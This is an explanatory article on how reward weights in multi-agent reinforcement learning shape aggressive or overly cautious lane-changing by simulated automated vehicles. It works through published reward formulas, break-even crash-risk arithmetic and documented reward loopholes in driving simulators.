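# Reward weights in multi-agent reinforcement learning for lane changing: aggressive and overly cautious driving

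## How vehicles learn to change lanes from a weighted reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers use it to teach automated vehicles to change lanes in simulated traffic. When several vehicles learn on the same road at once and affect one another, the method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The formula is usually a weighted sum that adds points for speed and for reaching the correct lane or exit, and subtracts points for collisions and, often, for lane changes. A designer chooses the weights, and their balance helps determine whether the trained vehicles force their way into small gaps or hang back until they miss their exit.

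Most of this work studies roads shared by two kinds of vehicle. Connected automated vehicles (CAVs) exchange data with one another and follow the learned program. Human-driven vehicles (HDVs) follow a fixed model of how people drive, so no human takes part in the simulation.

### A car, a gap and an exit

A car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) in the middle lane of a three-lane freeway. Its exit is 200 m ahead, about 14 seconds away. The lane to its right has a small gap between two cars.

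The agent is a car whose decisions come from the learned program. The state is the situation at a given moment. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A DRL-based Multiagent Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Networks*, simulated a freeway with an exit and described each vehicle by its speed, position, lane and intended exit. They left the intended exit blank for human-driven vehicles, since other vehicles generally cannot observe it. Real vehicles always work with partial information like this. At each time step the car picks an action: change left, keep lane or change right. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action.

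After every action the car receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one simulated run), usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the car decides once a second and earns its reward only on reaching the exit, 14 steps away. That reward now counts for 87% of its full value if γ = 0.99, but only 4% if γ = 0.8. A low discount factor can therefore cancel out a large weight on reaching the exit.

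The Q-value of an action is the return the car can expect if it takes that action now and drives as well as possible afterwards. If nine in ten attempts to enter the gap succeed and earn 10 points, and one in ten ends in a crash that scores −50, the Q-value of "change right" is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If keeping the lane and looking for a later gap has a Q-value of 6, the best policy is to wait.

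Nobody gives the car these numbers. In Q-learning, the method that Dong and colleagues used, a network starts from arbitrary guesses. The car acts, collects a reward r and arrives in a new state, and training moves the old guess towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state. If all goes well the guesses settle on values that satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

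where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Dong and colleagues ran 800,000 steps of this. For the first 200,000 the vehicles acted at random, and after that they still took a random action with probability 0.3. The randomness has a purpose, because a car that never tries the gap never finds out what the gap is worth.

### Several cars learning at once

When one car learns among cars that follow fixed rules, it can treat them as part of the environment because the way they respond does not change. This no longer holds when several cars learn at once, since each car's behavior changes as it learns. For example, one car may learn that the vehicle behind a gap tends to yield, while that vehicle learns that closing the gap earns a higher reward.

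The standard model for multi-agent lane changing is a Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, a state, the actions open to each agent, a rule for how their combined actions change the state, and a reward for each agent. Designers can give all the vehicles the same reward or give each its own. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, warn that ignoring other vehicles' decisions can make a policy either risky or overly conservative. They tested this on a forced merge from a ramp. They trained one policy on a single vehicle among cars that followed a fixed driving model, and another on nine vehicles learning together, with the same reward design. In 100 merges into traffic recorded on the I-80 freeway, the policy trained alone averaged 3.6 crashes over five training runs, while the jointly trained policy had none. In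 500 simulated merges among cars that held their speed, the two policies had about the same number of crashes (15.6 and 15.4). Among simulated cars that followed the fixed driving model, neither policy crashed, but the jointly trained one was slower, averaging 5.7 m/s compared with 9.7 m/s for the other.

Two techniques make joint training manageable. With parameter sharing, all the agents use one network but give it their own observations, so each vehicle's experience improves the shared policy and the network need not grow as vehicles join. With centralised training and decentralised execution, the training software has access to the whole road and every vehicle's actions, but after training each vehicle decides using only its own observations. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) is a current example, in which CAVs learn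 to change lanes to form platoons. Dong and colleagues also describe their system this way, but the description fits only loosely because their network pools data from all the CAVs at every step, so the vehicles still need the data link while driving.

### The simulated road

Training involves many crashes, so it happens in a traffic simulator. *Graph Reinforcement Learning Application to Co-operative Decision-Making in Mixed Autonomy Traffic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the common simulators, including SUMO and highway-env. The road that Dong and colleagues built in SUMO is typical. It is 500 m long and has three lanes, with exits at 200 m and 400 m. It carries CAVs, each bound for one of the exits, and HDVs, whose density the researchers vary. They let vehicles collide during lane changes so the policy can learn from the collisions.

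In many of these studies the policy chooses only the lane. A car-following model sets the speed, most often the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes acceleration as

a = a_max · [ 1 − (v / v_desired)^δ − (s* / s)² ]

where v is the car's speed, s the gap to the car in front, s* the gap it ought to have at that speed and δ an exponent, commonly 4. On an open road the last term vanishes and the car accelerates towards its desired speed; as s shrinks below s* the car brakes. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, used settings under which a car at 10 m/s, following another at equal speed, ought to have a gap of 25 m. This division of labour limits what "aggressive" can mean. Where the formula controls speed, the policy cannot tailgate by choice, and its aggression shows only in the gaps it enters. In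 the merging study by Yan and Liu it is the other way round: the policy controls acceleration, and the merge itself is compulsory.

### The weighted sum and its scale

In general form the reward at each step is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r measures one thing, such as speed or whether a collision occurred, and each w is a reward weight. Penalties are subtracted. Dong and colleagues use four terms, for intended exit, speed, collisions and lane changes. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) uses two. Its reward is the vehicle's speed times one weight, minus another weight whenever the vehicle changes lane. Without discounting, a lane change increases the total reward if the extra speed, summed over the following steps, exceeds the lane-change weight divided by the speed weight. If that ratio is 10, a gain of 2 m/s has to last more than five steps.

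Doubling both weights leaves the ratio at 10 and the decision unchanged. More generally, multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every reward by c, and therefore every return and expected return, however many terms the reward has. The Q-values of 4 and 6 in the example become 4c and 6c, so waiting is still better. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) proves this through Q-values, and *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gets the same result from the linearity of expectation. A designer with four weights can therefore fix one at 1 and choose only the other three. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy, so a unique set of weights cannot be inferred from a vehicle's behaviour.

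The ratios between weights are meaningful only once the units of the reward terms are settled. A car at 14 m/s earns 14 points a step if the speed term is in metres per second, but 1 point if the term is speed as a fraction of a 14 m/s limit, as it is for Dong and colleagues. A speed weight of 1 in one paper may therefore count for fourteen times as much as the same weight in another. Some algorithms also add a term of their own. Zhang and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus a bonus, α times the randomness of the policy, to keep the car exploring. Multiplying the reward weights by ten without also raising α shrinks the bonus to a tenth of its relative size, so α is in effect one more weight.

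The scale of the reward can also affect how well training goes, even when it doesn't change the best policy. Many algorithms adjust the network in proportion to the advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out than expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, warns that very large advantages make these adjustments too large and tiny ones make them vanish. The usual remedy is to rescale. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that the scale of the reward no longer affects standard policy-gradient learning once the software normalises returns to a fixed mean and spread. The practical effect varies. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), switching off reward scaling cut the score on one simulated balancing task from 848 to 715 and left another at 999. With three training runs per task, the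 uncertainty range for the 715 was 493 to 937, so the drop may not be real.

### Aggressive, overly cautious or badly trained

Dong and colleagues predicted both aggressive and overly cautious driving from the form of their weighted reward sum. Large weights on the exit and on speed should make vehicles change lanes and drive fast even when the decision is error-prone, while large weights on collisions and lane changes should make them drive conservatively even at the risk of missing the exit.

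"Aggressive" and "overly cautious" need definitions that an observer can check without looking at the reward weights. An aggressive policy accepts risky gaps to gain speed or complete its task, with more collisions or more forced braking as a result. In an extreme case from *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a high speed reward produced a policy that only accelerated, and collisions soon ended the runs. An overly cautious policy refuses not just dangerous gaps but also ones it could safely use, and so waits, blocks traffic or misses its exit.

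Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, offer a way to pin that qualification down. They assume the worst: the car approaching from behind in the target lane travels at the speed limit, and the car ahead in that lane is stationary. Moving over is safe if the approaching car is at least this far away:

braking distance from the speed limit + speed limit × time needed to move over

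The changing car must also have room to stop behind the stationary one. If the car in our scene takes three seconds to change lane and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 42 m to change lane plus 20 m to stop, or 62 m in total. A policy that repeatedly rejects gaps of this size when it needs to change lane is overly cautious, but one that enters a smaller gap may still be driving sensibly, because in flowing traffic the car ahead is also moving.

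Aggressive driving risks collisions, but excessive caution is also dangerous, in ways that a count of the cautious car's own collisions can miss. If our car lets gaps go by for ten seconds, it has 60 m left and must take whatever gap is there, stop in a moving lane, or miss its exit. Dong and colleagues saw vehicles stop like this in simulation when a conventional rule-based model controlled the CAVs. Vehicles bound for the second exit filled the right-hand lane before the first exit, so those that needed the first exit had to stop and wait, which backed up traffic. They all exited eventually, but the researchers thought such behaviour could cause severe accidents on a real road. Yan and Liu count collisions and failures to merge separately, so that the failures to merge reveal a policy that avoids collisions by staying in its lane.

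A third possibility is that the reward is fine and the training failed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car comes up behind two slow vehicles that block its way. It can reliably escape by dropping back, changing lane behind the slower neighbour and overtaking, but this loses reward before it gains any. Standard training never found this manoeuvre. The car trailed the slow vehicles in every test without colliding, and its total reward averaged 21. The researchers then added demonstrations from a crude rule-based driver early in training. With these alone the car escaped every time, but it crashed in 5% of tests and averaged 37. When they also penalised the policy, most strongly at first, for straying from that driver's choices, the car escaped every time without a collision and averaged 45. The original reward for overtaking was already twice the size of the collision penalty, although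 an observer who saw the trailing car as overly cautious might have blamed that penalty. The discount factor may also have contributed, because it was 0.8 and a reward ten steps ahead therefore counted for only 11% of its value in training.

The general check is whether another policy earns more under the same reward. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, apply a version of it by holding the driving reward fixed and comparing each trained policy with a tree search, a planner that simulates many possible continuations from the current traffic before choosing an action. One policy had learned to hold its speed or accelerate almost regardless of the traffic, and it chose the planner's action 34% of the time. Another, trained with the group's own method, did so 69% of the time. A mismatch is not always a mistake, because the planner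 is an approximation and two actions are sometimes nearly as good as each other. Both policies trained on the same driving reward, so its weights cannot explain the difference between them. The difference may come from the weights on two bonuses that the group's method adds during training, one for reaching unfamiliar traffic arrangements and one for coordinating with other vehicles. When the researchers set the coordination bonus too high, the vehicles learned to slow down and stay put.

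## Writing the reward terms for intention, speed, collisions and lane changes

A weight's effect depends on the formula of the term it multiplies. The 2020 study by Dong and colleagues is a useful example because later researchers reused and extended its four formulas, which were written for a freeway with two exits. Its system, the Graphic Convolution Q network, is a Q-learning network with a layer that combines each vehicle's data with data from nearby vehicles and other CAVs, so that a CAV can respond to traffic beyond the range of its own sensors. On the simulated road, CAVs may drive at 14 m/s and human-driven vehicles at 10 m/s. One CAV bound for each exit enters every ten seconds, in a random lane.

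### The intention reward

In *Facilitating connected autonomous vehicle operations using space-weighted information fusion*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained only one CAV on a four-lane ring road and gave it a single reward each time it reached its destination. Because a ring has no exit to miss, a car that never changed lanes still reached the destination and received between 76% and 90% of the trained policy's reward, depending on the traffic.

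On a freeway with exits, a car that never changes lane may not get off at all. For that road Dong and colleagues replaced the lump sum with a smaller reward at every time step, which depends on the car's lane and its position. Take a CAV bound for the second exit that has just passed the first. If x is its distance into this stretch and L the length of the stretch, it receives

+(1 − x/L) in the bottom lane, which leads to the exit

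−x/L in the top lane, farthest from the exit

Halfway along, the reward is +0.5 in the exit lane and −0.5 in the top lane. Nine-tenths of the way along, the rewards are +0.1 and −0.9. Both numbers fall as the exit approaches, but the difference between them is always 1, so the top lane never becomes worse relative to the exit lane as time runs out. The researchers wrote that tying the reward to position encourages early decisions. It does so only because a car that moves over early collects the extra point for more steps, and a flat reward of 1 for being in the exit lane would have the same effect.

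The published table of rewards covers only the top and bottom lanes. If the middle lane gives no reward, as a literal reading implies, the gain from moving from the middle lane into the exit lane shrinks from 1 to 0 as the exit approaches. A car still in the middle lane near the exit would then have the least incentive to change lanes.

Before the first exit, CAVs taking that exit lose up to 1 point a step in the top lane and earn a reward in the bottom lane. A penalty that grows towards the first exit is meant to keep CAVs bound for the second exit out of the bottom lane, leaving it free for those taking the first. However, the table applies this penalty to the top lane, which would push the cars bound for the second exit into the bottom lane. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so "top" is probably a misprint for "bottom".

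### Speed, collisions and lane changes

The speed reward is each CAV's speed divided by the speed limit, averaged over all CAVs. Since a car-following model controls acceleration in this study, the policy can raise the speed reward only by choosing lanes. With a speed limit of 14 m/s, a CAV stuck behind a human-driven vehicle at 10 m/s scores 10/14, or 0.71, and one with a clear lane scores 1.

The collision penalty is a fixed, large amount. In the ring-road study Dong and colleagues had already warned against making it too large, because the car would then drive extremely conservatively and travel slowly. The lane-change penalty is a constant for every lane change, including those that take a car to its exit. The total is

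R = w₁R_I + w₂R_V − w₃P_C − w₄P_LC

where R_I is the intention reward, R_V the speed reward, P_C the collision penalty and P_LC the lane-change penalty.

Dong and colleagues did not test their prediction that high w₁ and w₂ lead to aggressive driving and high w₃ and w₄ to excessive caution. They gave no values for the weights and did not compare policies trained with different ones. The prediction is also too simple, because the speed and intention rewards can conflict. A car bound for the second exit may earn the most speed reward in the left lane, and a high w₂ could keep it there until it misses the exit, even though it is not driving too cautiously.

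The numbering of reward weights can differ between papers, so comparing weights requires checking which term each one multiplies. *Graph Convolution-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2022) uses the same four terms, but its w₃ multiplies the lane-change penalty and its w₄ multiplies the collision penalty.

### A sum added to an average

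The intention reward is the sum of all the CAVs' scores, whereas the speed reward is an average. (The paper's text also describes the speed reward as a sum, but its formula divides by the number of CAVs.) The balance between the two therefore shifts with the number of CAVs, even if the weights stay the same.

Suppose there are four CAVs and w₁ = w₂ = 1. If one of them gets out from behind a human-driven vehicle, its speed score rises by 4/14, which raises the average by 1/14. If it moves from the top lane to the exit lane, the intention reward rises by 1, which is 14 times as much. With eight CAVs, the ratio is 28.

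Such a change is quite likely within one simulation. At the CAVs' entry rate, about four are heading for an exit at any moment if they all drive at the speed limit, and between eight and nine if congestion halves their speed. Congestion thus doubles the importance of intention relative to speed. It also makes overtaking less worthwhile, because the reward for one car's extra speed is halved while the lane-change penalty stays the same. The same weights would then favour fewer lane changes for speed, which could look like more cautious driving. Summing both terms or averaging both would remove the problem.

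### What the episode rewards show

Dong and colleagues trained with 0.2 human-driven vehicles entering per second and tested at five rates from 0.1 to 0.5, with ten episodes at each. The graph network's average total reward per episode ranged from 2,595 to 4,152, depending on traffic. The range was 827 to 3,200 for a comparison network that processed the vehicles as an ordered sequence, and about −7,000 to −10,000 for SUMO's rule-based lane-changing model.

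Yet the rule-based model got every vehicle out at its exit. Its low score may come largely from the queues at the exits, since a car waiting beside the ramp in the top lane loses nearly a full intention point at every step. Without the weights or a breakdown by term, we can't tell how much of the loss came from waiting and how much from collisions or lane changes. Unlike the rule-based model, the two networks were also trained on this score, so their lead shows that training raised the reward but is weaker evidence that they drove better.

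The researchers saw in the simulator's display that vehicles under both networks left by the correct exits without congestion or collisions. They reported no rates for collisions or missed exits, so the study measured neither aggression nor excessive caution. With ten episodes per setting, the graph network's advantage over the other network is uncertain in some settings. At 0.4 human-driven vehicles per second, the averages were 2,595 and 2,401, both with standard deviations of about 1,800.

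### Terms that later designs added

Four later studies added terms aimed at particular failures. *Decentralized Cooperative Lane Changing at Freeway Weaving Areas* (Hou and Graf, 2021) studied a stretch where vehicles entering from one ramp cross the paths of vehicles leaving by the next. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) trained vehicles to join a freeway from an acceleration lane. *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave lane advice to CAVs on a five-lane highway with several entrances and exits. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic* (Klimke, Völz and Buchholz, 2023) studied a city intersection where automated vehicles learned to wait in the wrong place.

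In the table, x is the position along a stretch or lane of length L, d the distance to the exit in metres, n the number of lanes between the car and the exit lane, and N the total number of lanes. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

| Term | Score per step, before weighting | Behaviour it pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (Dong and colleagues) | 1 − x/L in the exit lane, −x/L in the lane farthest from it | Moving to the exit lane |
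| Speed (Dong and colleagues) | Average of speed ÷ speed limit | Choosing faster lanes |
| Collision (Dong and colleagues) | Minus a large constant | Refusing risky gaps, and safe ones too if the constant is excessive |
| Lane change (Dong and colleagues) | Minus a constant for each change | Staying in lane |
| Improper change (Hou and Graf) | −1 for attempting a change that could cause a collision | Waiting for a safe gap |
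| Early staging (Ibork and colleagues, PALCAS) | −2(σ(d/1000) − 0.5) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) | Keeping out of the exit lane while the exit is far off |
| Exit urgency (Ibork and colleagues, PALCAS) | −2(1 − σ(d/1000)) × n/(N − 1) ÷ (1 + exp(time left − time needed)) | Moving over before time runs out |
| Deadlock (Ibork and colleagues, Z-Merge) | −exp(−(x − L)²/10L) in the acceleration lane | Merging before the lane ends |
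| Reluctance (Klimke and colleagues) | Minus the distance to the stop line, for a lead vehicle that has stopped | Waiting at the line instead of far behind it |

### Separating bad lane changes from necessary ones

A flat lane-change penalty is as large for a safe, necessary change as for a reckless one. Hou and Graf kept a flat penalty with a weight of 1 and added a penalty with a weight of 5 for attempting a change that could cause a collision. They found these weights by trial and error, as well as weights of 0.1 for speed and 1 each for lane position, emergency braking and following too closely. Their lane-position term has the same form as the intention reward above, including the constant difference of 1, but they sum every term over the same vehicles, which avoids the mismatch with speed.

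The published speed weight of 0.1 is hard to interpret because the formula does not specify units. If speed is in metres per second, driving at the limit of 65 mph (29 m/s) adds 2.9 points to the reward at each step, nearly three times the maximum from lane position. If speed is a fraction of the limit, it adds 0.1.

SUMO's own safety mechanism prevented collisions throughout, so the experiment could not test whether the penalty for improper changes prevents crashes. Average travel time was 29% lower than with the simulator's model of human drivers at the traffic level used in training and 42% lower in heavier traffic, but 13.7% higher in light traffic. Hou and Graf suggest that the vehicles had learned to drive conservatively in congestion and kept doing so when the road was clear.

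Researchers give different reasons for the flat penalty on lane changes. Dong and colleagues justified it by the crash risk of changing lanes in their ring-road study and by passenger comfort in their freeway study. *Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) justifies it by the harm that frequent changes do to traffic flow, and predicts that a larger penalty will make lane changing "more modest". These reasons could justify penalties of quite different sizes, but none of them justifies penalising a change towards the exit as heavily as a pointless one.

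*LCS-TF* (Das and Won, 2023) instead lists pointless lane changes and penalizes them. A vehicle loses 0.5 for trying to leave the road sideways, for changing lanes when the car ahead is already faster than it is, or for moving behind a slower car. It loses 5 for changing lanes with no traffic in front, the same as for a collision before weighting. The weights were not published. Das and Won set the values by extensive trial and error for optional lane changes. If a designer used the same list on a freeway with exits, a car on an empty road would lose 5 points for each lane it crossed to reach its exit.

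*Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses a simpler rule, with a reward for sideways movement towards the ideal lane and a penalty for movement away from it.

A term's name can also be misleading. *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing* (2024) has a penalty for "unnecessary" lane changes, but the penalty's formula gives vehicles a higher reward the closer they are to the rightmost lane. A car can therefore raise its reward by changing lanes to the right unnecessarily. On a road with right-hand exits, this would encourage through traffic to fill the exit lane, much as the rule-based vehicles did when they blocked the first exit in the study by Dong and colleagues.

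### Reaching the exit lane at the right time

The PALCAS reward has two timing terms. The early-staging penalty subtracts 0.76 points per step from a car in the exit lane when its exit is 2 km away, 0.24 at 500 m and 0.05 at 100 m. The urgency term compares the time left before the exit with the time the car needs to reach the exit lane, which is two seconds per lane in free traffic. For a car two lanes away, travelling at 25 m/s with safe gaps beside it, the urgency penalty is about 0.01 at 200 m and 0.43 at 50 m. Unlike the intention reward of 2020, the urgency term gives the car a stronger incentive to change lanes as the exit approaches.

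When the gap in the next lane is dangerous, the formula's estimate of the time needed becomes very long, and the penalty for the same car at 200 m rises from 0.01 to 0.45. The car can escape this penalty by moving over, so its incentive to leave its lane is strongest when leaving is most dangerous, although Ibork and colleagues describe the adjustment as discouraging unsafe changes. A separate safety term, with a weight of 0.5 against 0.4 for urgency and staging together, must counteract this incentive. A different formula applies to cars moving at less than 5 m/s within 50 m of the exit, and its penalty shrinks towards zero if no safe gap exists.

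The system nevertheless did well in simulation. When CAVs made up 60% of the traffic, 94.0% of them left at their exits and 2.5% collided. In one example, a car moved into the exit lane about 400 m before its exit. Without the urgency and staging terms, but with the safety term still in the reward, only 60.3% left at their exits and 26.3% collided. One possible explanation is that cars in the wrong lane had to cross traffic late. The result shows that the collision rate can depend heavily on terms designed mainly to get cars into the correct lane for their exits, but not which of the two terms mattered more, because the experiment removed both at once.

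### Waiting in the wrong place

A vehicle joining a freeway can avoid risk by stopping at the end of the acceleration lane, but then it is stuck. The deadlock penalty discourages this by growing as the vehicle nears the end. In a 100 m lane, the penalty is 0.08 points per step at 50 m from the end, 0.67 at 20 m and 1 at the end. PALCAS includes the same term with a weight of 0.1, but it was not enough on its own to prevent failed merges. When Ibork and colleagues removed urgency and staging but kept the deadlock penalty, the share of successful merges fell from 93.3% to 49.5%.

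In the Z-Merge study, Ibork and colleagues also passed each of six terms through the tanh function, which compresses any number to between −1 and 1, so that no single term would dominate. The weights therefore largely determine how much each term counts, but the study does not publish them. A lane change and a collision each score −1 before tanh and −0.76 after it. Being 6 m from a car in the target lane scores −2 before tanh and −0.96 after it, so before weighting, it is penalized more in a single step than hitting the car.

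With automated vehicles at 60% of traffic, Z-Merge achieved 93% successful merges, and 2.7% of its automated vehicles collided. A comparison system that only adjusted the gaps between vehicles would have ranked first on collisions alone, at 0.07%, but just 59% of its merges succeeded and its average speed was 9 m/s, against 23 m/s for Z-Merge.

Klimke and colleagues found that automated vehicles on the main road learned to stop far short of the intersection and let human-driven vehicles from the side road go through, even though the reward already penalized idling. This avoided conflicts but held up the road that had priority. The researchers added a reluctance penalty that applies only to a vehicle moving at less than 1 m/s with nobody in front of it, and that grows with the distance to the stop line. If several vehicles qualify, only the one farthest back counts. At the chosen weight of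 0.01, the penalty per step is 0.5 for a vehicle stopped 50 m short of the line and zero for one waiting at it. The researchers chose that weight from observation and did not report results without the penalty.

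## Checking on paper what a set of weights pays for

A designer can work out part of a reward's effect before training by calculating the total reward for each course of action. This calculation requires only the weights, a few assumptions about the traffic and, for risky manoeuvres, the probability of a crash.

### The crash risk worth taking for an exit

Suppose a car has one last chance to move into its exit lane. If it succeeds, it earns B for reaching the exit. The lane change costs c whether or not it succeeds. A crash costs K and also forfeits B. If the car stays in its lane, it earns 0. With a crash probability of p, the expected reward for trying is

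(1 − p)B − c − pK

which is above 0 when

p < (B − c) / (B + K)

The right-hand side is the break-even collision probability. A policy that maximises the reward takes any gap with a collision probability below this value and rejects any gap above it.

With B = 10, c = 1 and K = 100, the break-even crash probability is 9/110, or 8.2%, about one crash in twelve attempts. Raising K to 1,000 lowers it to 0.9%. With K back at 100, raising c to 5 lowers it to 4.5%. Once c reaches 10, changing lanes never yields a net gain in expected reward, however safe the gap.

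The collision weight therefore sets how much risk the car accepts, but a gap with no risk is worth taking however large that weight is. The lane-change weight can stop cars from changing lanes at all, starting with those farthest from their exit. At c = 5, a car two lanes away would lose 10 points to gain 10, so it has no reason to start. If a trained car stays put beside an empty exit lane, the lane-change weight is a more likely cause than the collision weight, unless the network overestimates the risk, as it can. For example, with K = 1,000, a car that estimates a 0.5% risk as 1% refuses a gap it should take.

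If other gaps may come along later, waiting has some value V and the break-even crash risk falls to (B − c − V)/(B + K). In the earlier Q-value example (B = 10, K = 50, V = 6 and c = 0), the break-even was 4/60, or 6.7%, so a gap with a 10% crash risk was too dangerous. With no later chance, the break-even would be 16.7% and the same gap would be worth taking. A car trained with a one-time reward for making its exit should therefore accept riskier gaps as the exit approaches, even though its weights never change. A penalty for missing the exit raises the break-even further. If a crashed car also receives the penalty, the effect is the same as adding the penalty to B.

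Discounting makes taking the exit less worthwhile, because the car loses reward for the lane change now and receives B later. With the exit 14 steps away, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the break-even from 8.2% to 7.1%. At 0.8, the discounted B is smaller than the reward lost by changing lanes, so the car never moves over.

### Rewards that add up over time

The intention and speed rewards of Dong and colleagues add up at each step, so the total depends on how long the drive takes. One example is the 200 m before their second exit, assuming one car that stays in the exit lane at constant speed, one step per second, weights of 1, no discounting and no further reward after the exit.

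At 14 m/s the car needs 14.3 seconds and earns a speed reward of 1 per step, or 14.3 in total. At 7 m/s it needs 28.6 seconds and earns 0.5 per step, which also totals 14.3. Over a fixed distance, then, the speed reward gives the car no incentive to drive faster. The intention reward falls from 1 to 0 along the stretch and averages 0.5, so it totals 7.1 at 14 m/s and 14.3 at 7 m/s, which gives the car an incentive to drive slowly.

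Discounting changes the result, because the faster car collects its points sooner. The table treats the reward as building up smoothly over time.

| Discount factor per second | Speed reward, 14 m/s and 7 m/s | Intention reward, 14 m/s and 7 m/s | Sum, 14 m/s and 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 14.3 and 14.3 | 7.1 and 14.3 | 21.4 and 28.6 |
| 0.99 | 13.3 and 12.4 | 6.8 and 13.0 | 20.1 and 25.4 |
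| 0.8 | 4.3 and 2.2 | 3.1 and 3.8 | 7.4 and 6.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 the slower car still has the higher total, and with 0.8 the faster one does. A fixed time limit also favors speed, provided the car keeps driving and collecting reward until time runs out. Over 30 seconds, the speed reward adds up to 30 points at 14 m/s and 15 at 7 m/s. But a time limit doesn't stop the intention reward from favoring the slower car. In the first 20 seconds, the faster car collects its 7.1 points and leaves the road, while the slower one collects 13 and is still driving.

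Dong and colleagues' policy chose only lanes, so it could not slow to 7 m/s, but it could stay behind a human-driven vehicle at 10 m/s in the exit lane. Doing so raises the intention total from 7.1 to 10 and leaves the speed total unchanged.

The same arithmetic gives the point at which a late lane change stops being worthwhile. If the middle lane gives no reward, a car travelling at 14 m/s that moves from it into the exit lane d metres before the exit collects d²/5,600 points by the time it gets there. With a lane-change penalty of 1 and a crash penalty of 100, the break-even crash risk is 5.7% at 200 m, 0.8% at 100 m and zero at 75 m. From there on, the car scores more by missing its exit, because the published formulas contain no penalty for that. The distances depend on these assumed weights, but any lane-change penalty creates such a point when the intention reward falls to zero at the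 exit. A lump-sum reward would have made the car accept more crash risk over the same stretch.

Trained cars do find loopholes of this kind. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) studied Roach, a popular reward for city driving that rewards a car at each step for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero. Some policies learned to stop at green lights and wait for the red, when they could earn the full speed reward by standing still, at no risk. In many training runs this behavior eventually disappeared, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached a green light. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a car rewarded for every second at any positive speed learned to avoid collisions but remained too conservative. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists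 a small bonus for each collision-free step among the terms that researchers use. Over our 200 m, a bonus of 1 per second would come to 14.3 points at 14 m/s and 28.6 at 7 m/s.

A penalty for every step has the opposite danger. If the penalty is q for each step of waiting and K for a crash, which ends the run, a car that expects to wait more than K/q steps gets a smaller total penalty by crashing. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, describe a car that drives into a stationary obstacle for this reason, where a human driver would wait. They argue that adjusting the weights may ease the problem but doesn't solve it, because a penalty that applies only at the moment of impact doesn't penalize the risky approach. Their own reward adds a penalty for getting too close and applies no penalty when a run ends because it exceeds its time limit. In simulated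 intersections without traffic lights, it cut collision rates by an average of 21% relative to the rewards they compared it with.

### Nine published rewards put to the test

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of arithmetic to published work. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

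Seven of the nine rewards scored a drive that was certain to end in a crash above leaving the car parked, the opposite of what most people would prefer. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1 km route, the car got about 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. By Knox and colleagues' account of the formula, the damage from a total wreck subtracted only 0.00002 points, which the car could regain by driving 0.02 mm.

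A penalty that looks large can be small next to rewards that accumulate. Another of the seven subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle but added the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h gained 100 points in less than two steps. A third reward, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, subtracted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. A blocked car with more than about ten seconds left before the time limit and no way to get through would therefore lose fewer points by crashing than by waiting, much as Abouelazm and colleagues describe.

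Crashing can score higher than parking without being the best policy. Under the CARLA reward, a completed trip earns twice as much as a crash halfway, so a car that can drive safely should do so. The higher score for crashing matters when the car cannot drive safely, because under these seven rewards staying parked is never the better choice, however high the risk of a crash. In most of them, the main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the trip, which shrinks as the trip nears its end.

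For the two rewards that put the drives in the right order, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. This is the break-even calculation applied to a whole trip. They looked for the success probability p at which setting out and staying parked have equal value:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

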